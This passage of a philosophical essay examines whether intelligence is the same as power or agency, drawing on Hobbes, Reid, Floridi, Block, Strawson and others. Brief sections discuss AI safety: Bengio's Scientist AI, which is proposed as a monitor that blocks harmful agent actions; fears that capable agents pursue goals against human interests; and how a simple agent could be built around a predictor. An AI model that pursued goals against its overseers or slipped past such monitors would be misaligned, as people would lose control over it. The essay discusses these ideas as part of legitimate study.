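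The first reader found this sensible but saw a further difficulty. If intelligence is the ability to steer the world after allowing for resources, applying the definition requires a separate way to estimate resources and compare very different kinds. The reader compared a newly created superintelligent AI that can only talk to people with a person who has many powerful weapons. Which has the better resources depends on the situation and on how intelligent each is, because a channel for talking to people is far more useful to someone who knows what to say. We therefore cannot work out the value of the resources first, subtract it, and treat the remainder as intelligence.

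The reader also suspected that people who use Yudkowsky's definition have already decided that money and nuclear warheads do not count as intelligence. The definition itself does not exclude them, so it could equally well be a definition of power.

Another participant answered with a thought experiment about computer programs. Suppose that two programs, A and B, have the same resources, including computers and robots. If A is the stronger optimizer, it will get more done in less time or bring about a result that fits its goals much better. If two copies of a third program, C, have different resources, the better-equipped copy will do better despite having the same code. The participant used "intelligence" for the cleverness of the code and "power" for the available resources. That is an unusually narrow use of "power", since what a program can bring about depends on its code as well as its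 equipment.

These two comparisons turn the argument from independent variation into an experiment. They also partly resolve the first reader's difficulty, because one can give two programs the same resources without working out what those resources are worth. But the method doesn't help with the talking AI and the armed person, because their resources are hard to equalise.

A similar exchange took place under Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the preceding post in the series. One reader asked whether he was treating "wealth" and "power" as synonyms of intelligence. Someone replied that wealth and intelligence are both kinds of power, but that we think of wealth as outside the agent and intelligence as inside it. If the agent's surroundings change while the agent stays intact, its wealth will fluctuate but its intelligence will not. The commenter admitted that the boundary may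 be partly conventional. For example, a food or drug that someone needs in order to think at their usual level could count as part of either their intelligence or their surroundings.

The drug is hard to classify, but this does not affect the case of the king. The drug's user would reason worse without it, whereas a king who lost his crown would reason just as he did before, and the only difference would be that nobody carried out his orders. The crown therefore adds to his power without improving his cognitive ability, and the argument needs only one such resource.

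### Passwords and growing fortunes

Power can also come from something in a person's head that isn't intelligence, such as a password. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, describes what it calls "keyholder" power, which people have when the world is full of locks that only they can open. A billionaire is powerful because banks and companies respond to his password, signature and identity documents. A promised king in a fantasy novel is powerful because he has inherited an ancient key, or because he is the right person.

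Knowledge of a password is as internal to a person as knowledge of algebra. But knowing a random password takes no cleverness and helps with nothing else. Suppose a guard tells a prisoner the combination to her lock. She now has a power that depends on her memory, but she is no better at opening other locks. If she had worked out the combination from the clicks of the dial, she could probably open other locks of the same kind.

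The essay associates intelligence with gaining powers that nobody meant to grant, as a hacker does. This suggests revising the view that equates intelligence with power, so that intelligence is how fast an agent's power grows instead of how much it has. A king who inherited everything and added nothing would then get no credit for his army. The essay rejects this idea too, because assets make it easier to acquire more assets, so growth in power depends heavily on how much power one has at the start. Someone who leaves a billion dollars in an ordinary savings account, for example, will earn more in a year than most clever people earn in a lifetime.

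### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, published on May 16, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner then asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had basically defined intelligence as power. In the essay's subtitle, he adds that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

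Patel calls such leaders obviously competent and clever, but people who imagine a superintelligent machine do not imagine a more extreme head of state. He thinks leaders owe their power mostly to authority and trust.

The objection still applies to Patel's original definition even though it requires success across many domains, because high office is useful in nearly all of them. A dictator can order others to produce more steel, change a film's ending or strengthen the national chess team. The objection applies less to Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", since Stalin would have no Soviet state to command in most of them.

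Stalin is also an awkward example for those who separate intelligence from power. He did not inherit his office, and defeating his rivals in the 1920s took planning, a good memory and shrewd judgement of people. A commenter on the essay complained that Patel treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical, although power often depends on a wider set of abilities. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* likewise suggests that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because people don't usually have the thinking behind charisma in mind when they talk about intelligence. Someone who equates intelligence with power could therefore agree that Stalin was highly intelligent and find the conclusion merely exaggerated.

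Comparisons between two people nearly always allow this kind of reply, since the two differ in many ways. The heiress is a better example because she is the same person before and after her inheritance.

The Stalin example may also seem stronger than it is because of what people associate with "power". Another online essay, *Three Notions of “Power”*, guesses that most people intuitively see dominance as the main form of power. One animal or person dominates another if the second backs down when the first is aggressive. Nobody in this debate equates intelligence with dominance. Those who equate it with power mean the power to bring about results in general, such as finding a cure for a disease. Still, Stalin had a great deal of this broader power too, so the example keeps much of its force.

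### Prudence as one power among many

Hobbes divides powers into natural and instrumental, and counts a good mind as only one power among many. In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he writes that the greatest human power consists of the powers of many people, united by their consent in one person who can use them as he wishes. The king has this kind of power, so none of his own faculties has to be outstanding when he can use everyone else's.

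Hobbes also calls the sciences "small power", because few people have them and only those who have some science can recognise it in others. Building fortifications and war machines does bring power, because everyone can see that it helps to win wars. This work depends on mathematics, but people credit the craftsman. If Hobbes is right, the prisoner's studies would not make her very powerful even if she were free, unless she turned them into something other people could see and use.

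In the same chapter, Hobbes also defines a person's worth as the price others would give for the use of that person's power. An able general is therefore worth a lot in wartime and much less in peacetime, even though he is just as good at planning battles.

Field (2014) shows in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes had not always thought of power in this way. In two earlier books, *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642), he identified a person's power with the faculties of body and mind. He thought riches and high office deserved honour only as signs of the strength, wisdom or other advantages by which someone had acquired them. Field argues that by the time of *Leviathan*, Hobbes saw individual power as a product of society that may have nothing to do with natural faculties. The earlier view resembles inferring talent from success. That inference may be reasonable when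 someone has made their own fortune, but not when they have inherited it, because the fortune is then evidence of another person's talent.

The earlier books also show how much the effects of power depend on other people. Field describes two people racing to grab an apple. The slower one can run perfectly well, but this does not help while the other is faster. Similarly, if a neighbouring ruler raises a larger army, the king may lose control of a border province even though he and his own soldiers have not changed. Reasoning does not depend on other people in this way. If everyone else in the country became better at mathematics, the prisoner's IQ score would fall, because it compares her with them, but she could still solve every problem she could solve before.

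### Reid on thinking and doing

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid divided the powers of the mind into intellectual and active ones and wrote a book about each, *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) and *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Remembering, judging and reasoning are intellectual powers, while the power to carry out a piece of work is an active one.

Reid thought that the two kinds operate together. He held that the mind is active to some degree in everything it understands. He also argued that active power requires a will, and that nobody can will something without some idea of what it is. A being with no understanding could therefore have no active power.

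Reid believed that active power never occurs without some intellect, but his position is compatible with the separating view, because requiring some understanding doesn't mean requiring a lot of it. The king has to know roughly what an invasion is before he can order one. Once he knows that, he could double the size of the invasion by doubling his army, without understanding anything more.

Reid also held that people have immediate control only over certain movements of their own bodies and over the direction of their thoughts. Any further effects depend on how the rest of the world responds. In this immediate sense, the king's power to invade is the power to move his tongue or his pen, which the prisoner also has. Her chess shows that she has more control than he does over a long train of thought. Most of the difference in their power therefore comes from what happens after they speak or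 write, because messengers and soldiers act on his words and guards ignore hers.

### Abilities and what they depend on

The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) and *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), distinguished an ability from its exercise, from the opportunity to exercise it and from its "vehicle". The vehicle is the physical ingredient or structure that gives something its ability. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, which is the vehicle of that ability. One can weigh the alcohol but not the ability itself.

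The vehicle of the prisoner's ability to play chess is presumably her brain. Her ability to walk to the sea also depends on her legs, though she lacks the opportunity to use it. The king's brain is the vehicle of his reasoning, but nothing in his body explains his ability to conquer a neighbouring country. That depends on weapons, soldiers' pay and a general habit of obeying kings. If anything contains the vehicle of this ability as whisky contains alcohol, it is the kingdom. One could therefore say that the power to conquer belongs to the kingdom and that the king's orders set it in motion.

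Kenny warned against reducing an ability either to its exercise or to its vehicle. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss called these mistakes the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy. Scoring intelligence purely by what an agent has achieved risks the exercise fallacy, because a mathematician keeps her ability while she is asleep. Measuring a country's power by counting its tanks risks the vehicle fallacy, because a country with more tanks may still lose the war.

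Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called "ableness". Roughly, a person's abilities are what she can do in suitable conditions, while her ableness is what she can do in the conditions she is actually in. Which one matters depends on our purpose. Someone judging how well a society treats its members should ask about ableness, because the prisoner still has the ability to walk to the sea even though her imprisonment prevents her from doing so.

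The distinction is close to the one between general and specific abilities. The king, like anyone who can speak, has the general ability to give orders. His coronation put him in a position where people obey those orders, and exile would remove him from it.

Intelligence belongs with abilities here, since people do not think less of the prisoner's mind because her door is locked. If a defender of the equating view takes power to be ableness, the locked door is a counterexample. If the defender takes it to be ability, the defender can explain both the door and the crown, but singing and lifting weights are abilities too. If the prisoner loses her voice for good, she loses an ability and not just an opportunity, yet she becomes no less intelligent. The defender could reply that only the abilities that come from thinking count. But this reply relies on a prior idea of what it is to think well,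 which is what the separating view calls intelligence.

### One model, two sets of permissions

Companies can make two copies of a piece of software and give them different permissions, which nobody can do with a person. Suppose an AI company trains one model and sells it as two products. Anyone can buy the standard version, which has safeguards that block requests about hacking and dangerous biology. The expert version lacks these safeguards, and only organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

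A security company with the expert version could get help that an ordinary customer could not get from the standard one. Both would be using the same model, which would not become more intelligent when the developer approved an application. As with the prisoner's door, permission changes what someone can do but not their cognitive ability. Anyone who judged the two products only by their results on the blocked tasks would rate the expert version higher, but they would be measuring the safeguards.

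The safeguards are part of the product, so it is fair to describe the two versions as different systems with different capacities. But this difference need not make the version with safeguards less intelligent. If one of two chemists with the same training refuses to make poisons, her refusal is as much a part of her as her training is, and it affects what she produces. It does not mean that she knows less chemistry or reasons less well about it. There would be a stronger case for calling the model less intelligent if a safeguard made it worse at thinking about everything, as a sedative might do to a chemist.

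### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Someone who still wants to use "intelligence" for the power to act may reply that people can define words as they like. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such disputes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

One of Chalmers's examples comes from the psychologist William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being first to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then beside it and behind it. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they have said which meaning they intend.

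If the two sides stop using the word "intelligence", they can agree that the prisoner reasons better and the king can bring about more, and the question of which is more intelligent disappears. The argument from independent variation therefore shows that there are two properties, but it cannot show by itself which should be called intelligence. Ordinary usage favours separating intelligence from power, since hardly anyone would say that the heiress became more intelligent on Monday. But a writer who openly states that they are using the word differently has not made a factual mistake.

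Dropping or redefining the word "intelligence" would not settle every disagreement between the two sides. They may still disagree about how much power a person gains by reasoning better, whether anyone can measure the quality of reasoning except through its results, and whether something that had never acted could have learned to reason. Barack and Jaegle would also deny that a person has an ability to perform well that stays the same when they move from a cell to a palace.

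Calling both scientific ability and power "intelligence" can also lead people into bad inferences. Patel believes that discussions of AI often conflate systems that are superintelligent in science and technology with systems that seek power. Inferring the second from the first requires evidence about how scientific ability leads to power, and using the same word for both makes it easy to overlook this. People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a system reasons badly because it controls very little.

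A definition that equates intelligence with power makes it hard to ask why some clever people have so little power. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Under this definition, we would have to say that he was not very intelligent by the time he died. If we keep the two words separate, we can say that he was intelligent but not powerful, and then look for the reasons.

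## The view that agency and intelligence are independent

Some clever people achieve little despite having money, freedom and good health, because they hardly ever start anything. Some brain injuries take away most of a patient's initiative while leaving much of their reasoning intact. The independence view holds that agency can exist without intelligence and that intelligence can exist without agency, though either claim could be true without the other. For instance, a bacterium might pursue food without thinking, even if nothing could think without being able to act.

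### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have agency but not intelligence. These models learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," he wrote. In his view, the models act successfully and can improve their behaviour, but they do not think, reason or understand.

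This claim relies on an undemanding idea of agency that Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), they required an artificial agent to affect its surroundings and respond to them, work without direct outside control, and learn from past interactions. They did not require it to have a goal. Floridi contrasts this kind of agent with a sea wave, which affects the world but cannot learn to do so better.

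Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Floridi contrasts this approach with a "standard view", on which agents need mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause their intentional actions. On that view, a system that understood nothing could hardly be an agent, so Floridi's claim depends on choosing the less demanding definition of agency.

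His definition also makes it hard to say that these agents have no intelligence at all. Learning is part of cognitive ability, so a system that learns from experience has some. Floridi puts the word "learn" in quotation marks, presumably because he thinks the models do something less than human learning. He mainly denies that they grasp meaning, since he holds that they work only on the form of a text. "Agency without understanding" would describe his position more exactly than "agency without intelligence".

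Floridi (2026) maintains this position in *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish translation of a 2025 Italian book, where he presents AI as a new form of agency and not a kind of intelligence. He expects people to use the term "AI" one day as they now use "horsepower", without expecting an engine to resemble a horse. Montanucci (2026), reviewing the Italian edition in *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, adds that on Floridi's account artificial agents lack intentions, consciousness and the capacity to set their own purposes. They therefore have agency but lack one part of initiative, which is setting a goal.

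Floridi also explains how a machine could succeed without understanding anything. People adapt the machine's surroundings to suit it, which he calls "enveloping". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of one of his earlier books, gives the example of a dishwasher, which works because its designers enclosed the dishes in a box that suits the machinery. Floridi thinks that people similarly help AI by turning difficult tasks, which take skill, into complex ones, which take a lot of computation. If he is right, some of what AI systems can do depends on people adapting tasks and surroundings to suit them.

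### Clean dishes and blank puzzle pieces

In 2023, Floridi supported his claim partly with examples of AI failures. Google's chatbot Bard had made a factual mistake in a public demonstration, and the company lost more than $100 billion in stock value. ChatGPT could not work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Other models struggled with simple arithmetic. AI systems have since produced original mathematical proofs, so these examples are badly out of date and are no longer evidence that language models cannot reason.

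Another of Floridi's arguments doesn't depend on the models failing. In an interview in Public Seminar (2025), he points out that very different processes can produce the same result. A visitor who sees clean dishes in his kitchen, for example, cannot tell whether he or the dishwasher washed them. He also imagines an AI system assembling a million-piece jigsaw puzzle on a transparent screen. A person on the other side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* emerge and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces knows which ones show sky and which show buildings. But the pieces are blank on the machine's side, so it matches them only by shape and could complete the puzzle without knowing that there was a picture.

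Better performance would not weaken this argument, but the argument does not show that the models lack intelligence. If clean dishes don't show how someone washed them, they also don't show that the process was unintelligent. Floridi therefore needs a separate reason to think that the models understand nothing. In the interview, he relies on the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers only manipulate symbols by rules and that this can never amount to understanding what the symbols mean.

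The jigsaw illustrates Searle's view but does little to support it. Patterns in text depend partly on what the text is about, whereas the shape of a jigsaw piece usually has nothing to do with the picture printed on it. Sentences about fire often mention heat and smoke because fires are hot and smoky. A system that learns enough of these patterns may form a model of the things people write about, and modelling one's surroundings is part of cognitive ability. People can still dispute whether this counts as understanding, but a puzzle with blank pieces leaves out the link between patterns and subject matter that the dispute is about.

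The comparison with horsepower might count against Floridi. An engine is not a horse, but it does deliver the power that the unit measures. Someone who thinks that machines are intelligent could likewise argue that a program that solves problems has intelligence, even though it has no brain.

### Intelligence without agency instead

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) say that Floridi's phrase "reverses the ontological order", because in their view language models have intelligence but lack agency. They prefer to call the models "(collective) intelligence without agency", collective because the intelligence comes from the writing of millions of people. They describe ChatGPT as a library that talks.

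Their first complaint is that Floridi's idea of agency is too liberal. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is only an event. A system's output does not become an action just because the system produced it. They require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
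- *Normativity*: things can go well or badly for the system by its own standards, which come from what it needs in order to continue existing.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its own behaviour and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds its parts and the membrane around them. Because of how it is built, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous. It also produces its own movement. By contrast, a patient benefits from a nurse's care, but that care is not the patient's action, because the patient is not its source.

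ChatGPT, by contrast, depends on people and machines to keep it running, and its developers set the standards used to correct it in training. It meets the third condition only in part. A prompt starts it, but it then builds on its own earlier output, and engineers can give it memory, tools and ways of checking its plans. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions give the model a larger part in originating what it does. They still deny that it is a genuine agent, because it doesn't sustain itself or have standards of its own.

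Their second complaint is that Floridi never properly justifies his claim that the models lack intelligence. One could describe a human brain, at a fine enough level, as a collection of dumb random processes, so it is not enough to dismiss language models as merely statistical, as people often do. The abilities of a complex system depend on how its parts are organised. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* also rejects Floridi's claim that the models lack intelligence, and questions whether they are agents. On its account, an agent is roughly something that things can be "up to".

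The three conditions fit living things well but are very hard for machines to meet. A robot that explored a forest for years, chose its own projects and repaired its own motors might fail the first condition because it did not make its own parts, though most people would call it an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the robot's goals ultimately come from its makers, but a person can also act on a goal that came from someone else.

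They also grant that an "autonomous agent" can mean an automatic system that works efficiently through a series of tasks, and that language models with the right additions may already qualify in this sense. In 2024 they left open whether a machine could do this well without genuine agency. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, which on their account suggests that it can. Much of their disagreement with Floridi is therefore about the word "agency". Both sides could agree that a chatbot produces useful text, does not maintain itself and did not choose its own purposes, but still disagree about whether its processing is intelligent.

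### How much can an agent do without thinking?

The bacterium is a better example of agency without intelligence than the chatbot, though even a bacterium has to detect and respond to differences in its surroundings. Whether it supports the independence view depends on how much agency one means.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung divides agency into five dimensions. Goal-directedness, at its simplest, is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different situations. Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else intentionally stepping in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another's help. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality means acting for reasons. A being can score high on some of these and low on others, so it may make no sense to ask which of two beings has more agency overall.

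All living things have the first three to at least a small degree. But Dung thinks that even the simplest planning and intentionality require a non-trivial amount of intelligence, and that the ability to make coherent long-term plans is probably closely tied to general intelligence. If so, the first half of the independence view holds only for simple agency, such as a bacterium's pursuit of sugar.

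Initiative, at least in the sense of acting unprompted, is one of the parts of agency that need little intelligence. Dung notes that ChatGPT acts only when prompted, whereas a program that plays a video game may act continuously without a prompt. The game program does more on its own, even if it can only dodge obstacles while the chatbot can discuss philosophy. Setting a worthwhile goal is harder. Dung's higher level of autonomy requires a being to learn about the world and develop new goals that its designer did not intend, as cats and other mammals do.

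### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that behaves intelligently but has no intelligence of its own. He was attacking the idea that being intelligent in conversation is just the ability to give sensible answers to whatever anyone says. This idea comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

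Suppose that the conversation lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain number of characters in that time, so only finitely many conversations are possible. Imagine that programmers list them all and store in the machine every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is over.

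Such a machine only searches a list, yet it could answer any remark sensibly, so it would count as intelligent under the definition Block was attacking. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

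Unlike the king, who relies on an army, Block's machine contains its whole table and needs no special help from its surroundings. Someone could therefore discount every outside resource and still wrongly conclude that the machine was intelligent.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, far fewer than in a real conversation, there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different series of remarks after thirty turns. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the table even if each series took up only one atom.

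Block had foreseen this reply. He was criticising a claim about what intelligence is, and if intelligence were only the capacity to answer sensibly, then anything with that capacity would be intelligent, including a machine that could exist only in a much larger universe. This seems right as an objection to a definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal to anyone who uses behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A machine of realistic size cannot store an answer to every possible conversation, so if it keeps answering new questions sensibly, it must be working out many of the answers from something more compact. The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Scott Aaronson have both used limits of this kind to defend conversation as a test of intelligence.

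For the same reason, Block's machine is a poor model of a chatbot. A language model is far too small to hold such a table, and Floridi himself accepts that the models restructure what they learned in training rather than just repeating it. The table shows only that a system could in principle behave sensibly without intelligence, not that any existing system does.

The table machine is also not much of an agent, because it speaks only when someone speaks to it. One could imagine a larger table that specified how a robot should move in response to every possible series of sights and sounds. The robot would look for food, avoid danger and seem to learn from its mistakes, since the table would prescribe different movements after different experiences, even though the table itself would never change. Whether the robot would really be an agent is as uncertain as whether the original machine really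 converses.

### Creatures that can only watch

The usual example for the second half of the independence view is another thought experiment. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, a race of creatures rooted to the ground on a distant planet. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and are deeply interested in the local weather. They form beliefs about whether it will rain, and they want the sun to come out. But their bodies cannot produce any behaviour, and they are not even disposed to behave in any way.

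The last detail makes Weather Watchers different from people who cannot act. The gifted prisoner would walk to the sea if someone opened the door. Dung considers people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, and holds that they lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension of agency. They can still decide to do something and try to do it, whereas a Weather Watcher never tries to do anything and would not start if it had legs.

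Critics object that a creature like this could not want anything. Many philosophers hold that wanting something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there unless something else matters more. If a creature has no tendency to do anything about the weather under any conditions, it is hard to see what makes its state a desire for sunshine rather than a fear of it.

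Strawson answers that desires also involve feelings. A Weather Watcher that wants sun will be pleased when the clouds part and disappointed when they don't. People also have wishes they can do nothing to fulfill, such as wishing that a grandparent had survived a war. The critics can reply that people have such wishes only because they act on other desires. They can also ask what makes a feeling one of pleasure if it never leads a creature to seek more of the same thing.

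The objection applies more to desire than to thought. Even if it succeeds and the Weather Watchers have no desires, a creature that noticed how clouds, wind and rain go together, and could work out that a storm was coming, would still have considerable cognitive ability. To rule this out, a critic would need to show that beliefs also require a disposition to act. Some philosophers think they do, but this is less obvious than the same claim about desires, because a belief also affects what else one comes to believe.

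Being able to imagine the Weather Watchers does not show that nature could produce them. Brains use energy, and it is unclear why a brain that never controlled a body would evolve. Engineers would not face this difficulty, since they can build a predictor just for its predictions.

### A scientist that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, warns that highly capable AI agents might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. It suggests instead building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

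The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and how far these can affect the world. Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes and work towards them. Scientist AI would keep as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two. Although this division makes intelligence a part of agency, the proposal only requires that a system can have intelligence without the other parts.

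The system would have two main components. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, for example, the system would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and give a probability. It would have no preference about whether the doctor prescribed the drug. Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the system to check the behaviour of AI agents. The system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the probability was too high.

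The 2025 paper describes in detail what intelligence without agency might look like in a machine, but it is a research plan, and only a working system could show how capable such a machine can be. In June of that year Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea.

A common objection is that choosing what to compute is itself a kind of action. A hard problem allows far more lines of reasoning than there is time to follow, so a good problem-solver has to decide which one to try first, when to abandon it and what to look up. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that does not, and that learning to make them is much the same as learning to act. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly count choosing what to think about as a kind of steering.

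Strawson would probably disagree with part of this. In the essay *Mental Ballistics* (2003), he argued that most thinking is not action. People can set their minds to a problem and bring them back when they wander, but the ideas simply occur to them. If he is right, reasoning involves less action than it seems to. But the objection concerns setting one's mind to a problem, and he accepts that people do this.

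A better reply is that a system can choose its calculations purely according to whether they will make its answer more accurate, with no preference about what happens after someone reads the answer. It would then have some control over its own thinking without any aims for the outside world. It would also lack initiative in an important sense, because someone else would supply every question. This reply works less well for a scientist that needs new data. Deciding which experiment to run is still a choice about how to get an accurate answer, but running it changes the world and may require money, equipment and other people's cooperation. Scientist AI could leave the experiments to humans, but it would then be slower.

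It would also be easy to build an agent around such a system. A second program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. This is a reason for caution about the proposal's safety, but it fits the independence view quite well, because the second program could be very simple while nearly all the intelligence remained in the system that only answered queries.

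### Can a narrow system become a general agent?

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg also argue that intelligence alone does not produce a general agent. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. Some writers on AI risk fear that a system like this might become so intelligent that it starts to pursue aims outside its games.

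Jebari and Lundborg start from the view that agents act in ways they believe will satisfy their desires. They call an agent general if it can act in a wide variety of situations. A thermostat, on their account, is an extremely specialised agent, while a dog is a fairly general one. To act in a new kind of situation, a system needs desires relevant to that situation, and they argue that new desires can develop only from ones the system already has. A program whose desires all concern positions on a board therefore could not develop desires about anything else. It could become superintelligent at satisfying the desires it has without ever becoming a general agent.

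The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Jebari and Lundborg online. He agrees that agency and intelligence should be kept apart, but he objects to their use of the word "superintelligent". They cite Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals in a wide range of environments. The original definition has no "its" and concerns the ability to achieve goals in general, so an agent that is good at satisfying only one narrow desire does not score highly.

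Ngo shows why the extra word matters with the example of an agent whose only desire is never to do anything. It will succeed in almost every environment, even without memory, planning or learning. If intelligence is the ability to satisfy one's own desires, this agent is superintelligent, and so is a rock that wants to behave like a rock. Jebari and Lundborg add that a superintelligent system has to do better than humans, but this requirement does not rule the agent out, because humans eventually get hungry or bored and so are very bad at doing nothing.

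Measuring intelligence by an agent's success at its own goals is a problem because the agent can always improve its score by wanting less. The independence view needs an account of intelligence that does not reward easy goals. One could judge an agent's cognitive ability by how well it would do if it had other goals, or by how well it predicts and reasons. An agent that wants to do nothing would score badly on either test.

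Ngo's other objection is that desires have a second source. Jebari and Lundborg say that a system may come to want something new because it helps to satisfy an old desire, but training can also create desires by changing the system itself. An AI learning the strategy game StarCraft begins with no desires. As training adjusts it, it comes to want to win, or at least to behave as if it did. If new desires could come only from earlier ones, no system could acquire a first desire.

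One could count the training process as part of the agent from the start, in which case the desire to win did come from inside. Ngo thinks the line between the two is largely arbitrary. Wherever one draws it, a system that starts out narrow might become a general agent if its training is complex enough. Jebari and Lundborg may still be right that getting better at Go does not by itself give a program any interest in the outside world. But training a system on many different tasks that require it to pursue goals may make it both more intelligent and more of a general agent, even though neither property implies the other.

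## The view that intelligence depends on agency

If training a program to pursue goals also makes it more intelligent, the reason may be that intelligence depends on agency. Supporters of this view have made three different claims. One is that no mind becomes intelligent without acting. A bolder claim is that a thing is intelligent only while it is an agent. The third is that a system without enough agency may be narrowly intelligent, but not generally intelligent.

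One of these claims can be false while another is true. A person who becomes paralysed after forty years of learning by acting is a problem for the second claim but not the first. An assistant who could solve any problem her employer set, but could not choose one for herself, would be a problem only for the third.

### Acting as a form of experiment

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton defend the first claim in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They describe agency by seven capacities, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree:

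- *Representation*: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours available.
- *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals, and spending energy or thought on reaching them.
- *Expectation*: estimating how valuable the result of each available behaviour would be.
- *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour, using these estimates or some other criterion.
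- *Planning and self-monitoring*: working out and carrying through a sequence of actions over time.
- *Learning*: noticing when an outcome differs from what one expected, and revising the expectation.
- *Autonomy*: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton therefore count it as an agent, though one with a low profile. A grain of sand in the same current might follow the same path without being an agent.

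Representation, planning and learning are also parts of cognitive ability, so if agency includes them by definition, it is no surprise that intelligence needs agency. The more interesting question is whether choosing and carrying out actions improves these other capacities.

Chai and Railton argue that intelligence depends on agency, because an agent acts on an expectation that may turn out to be wrong. "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry," they write. Suppose that a robotic vacuum cleaner moves behind a sofa, where its map shows open floor, and hits a table leg. The collision shows that the map is wrong, and roughly where. Every action is therefore an experiment, whether or not the agent intends it as one.

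Passive observers can also learn from expectations that turn out to be wrong. Someone who expects a storm whenever a barometer's needle falls can learn from the days when no storm comes. But by watching alone, she may never find out whether the falling needle causes the storms. If she can push the needle down by hand and see that the sky stays clear, she will soon know. Acting lets a learner choose which beliefs to test and helps separate causes from things that merely happen together.

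Chai and Railton think evolution worked this way. Even the earliest agents had to solve the problems of surviving and reproducing, and they were suited to these problems because they could act and get feedback. Later agents could solve more kinds of problems in more kinds of environments, which is what Chai and Railton mean by intelligence. In their account, intelligence could emerge only because the agency that supported it evolved alongside it.

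Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton conclude that its independence helped it learn, because its designers' assumptions no longer limited what it could discover. This is good evidence that acting can teach a system a great deal, but AlphaZero had only a small part of what people mean by initiative. It chose its moves, but its designers chose the games and decided what counted as winning.

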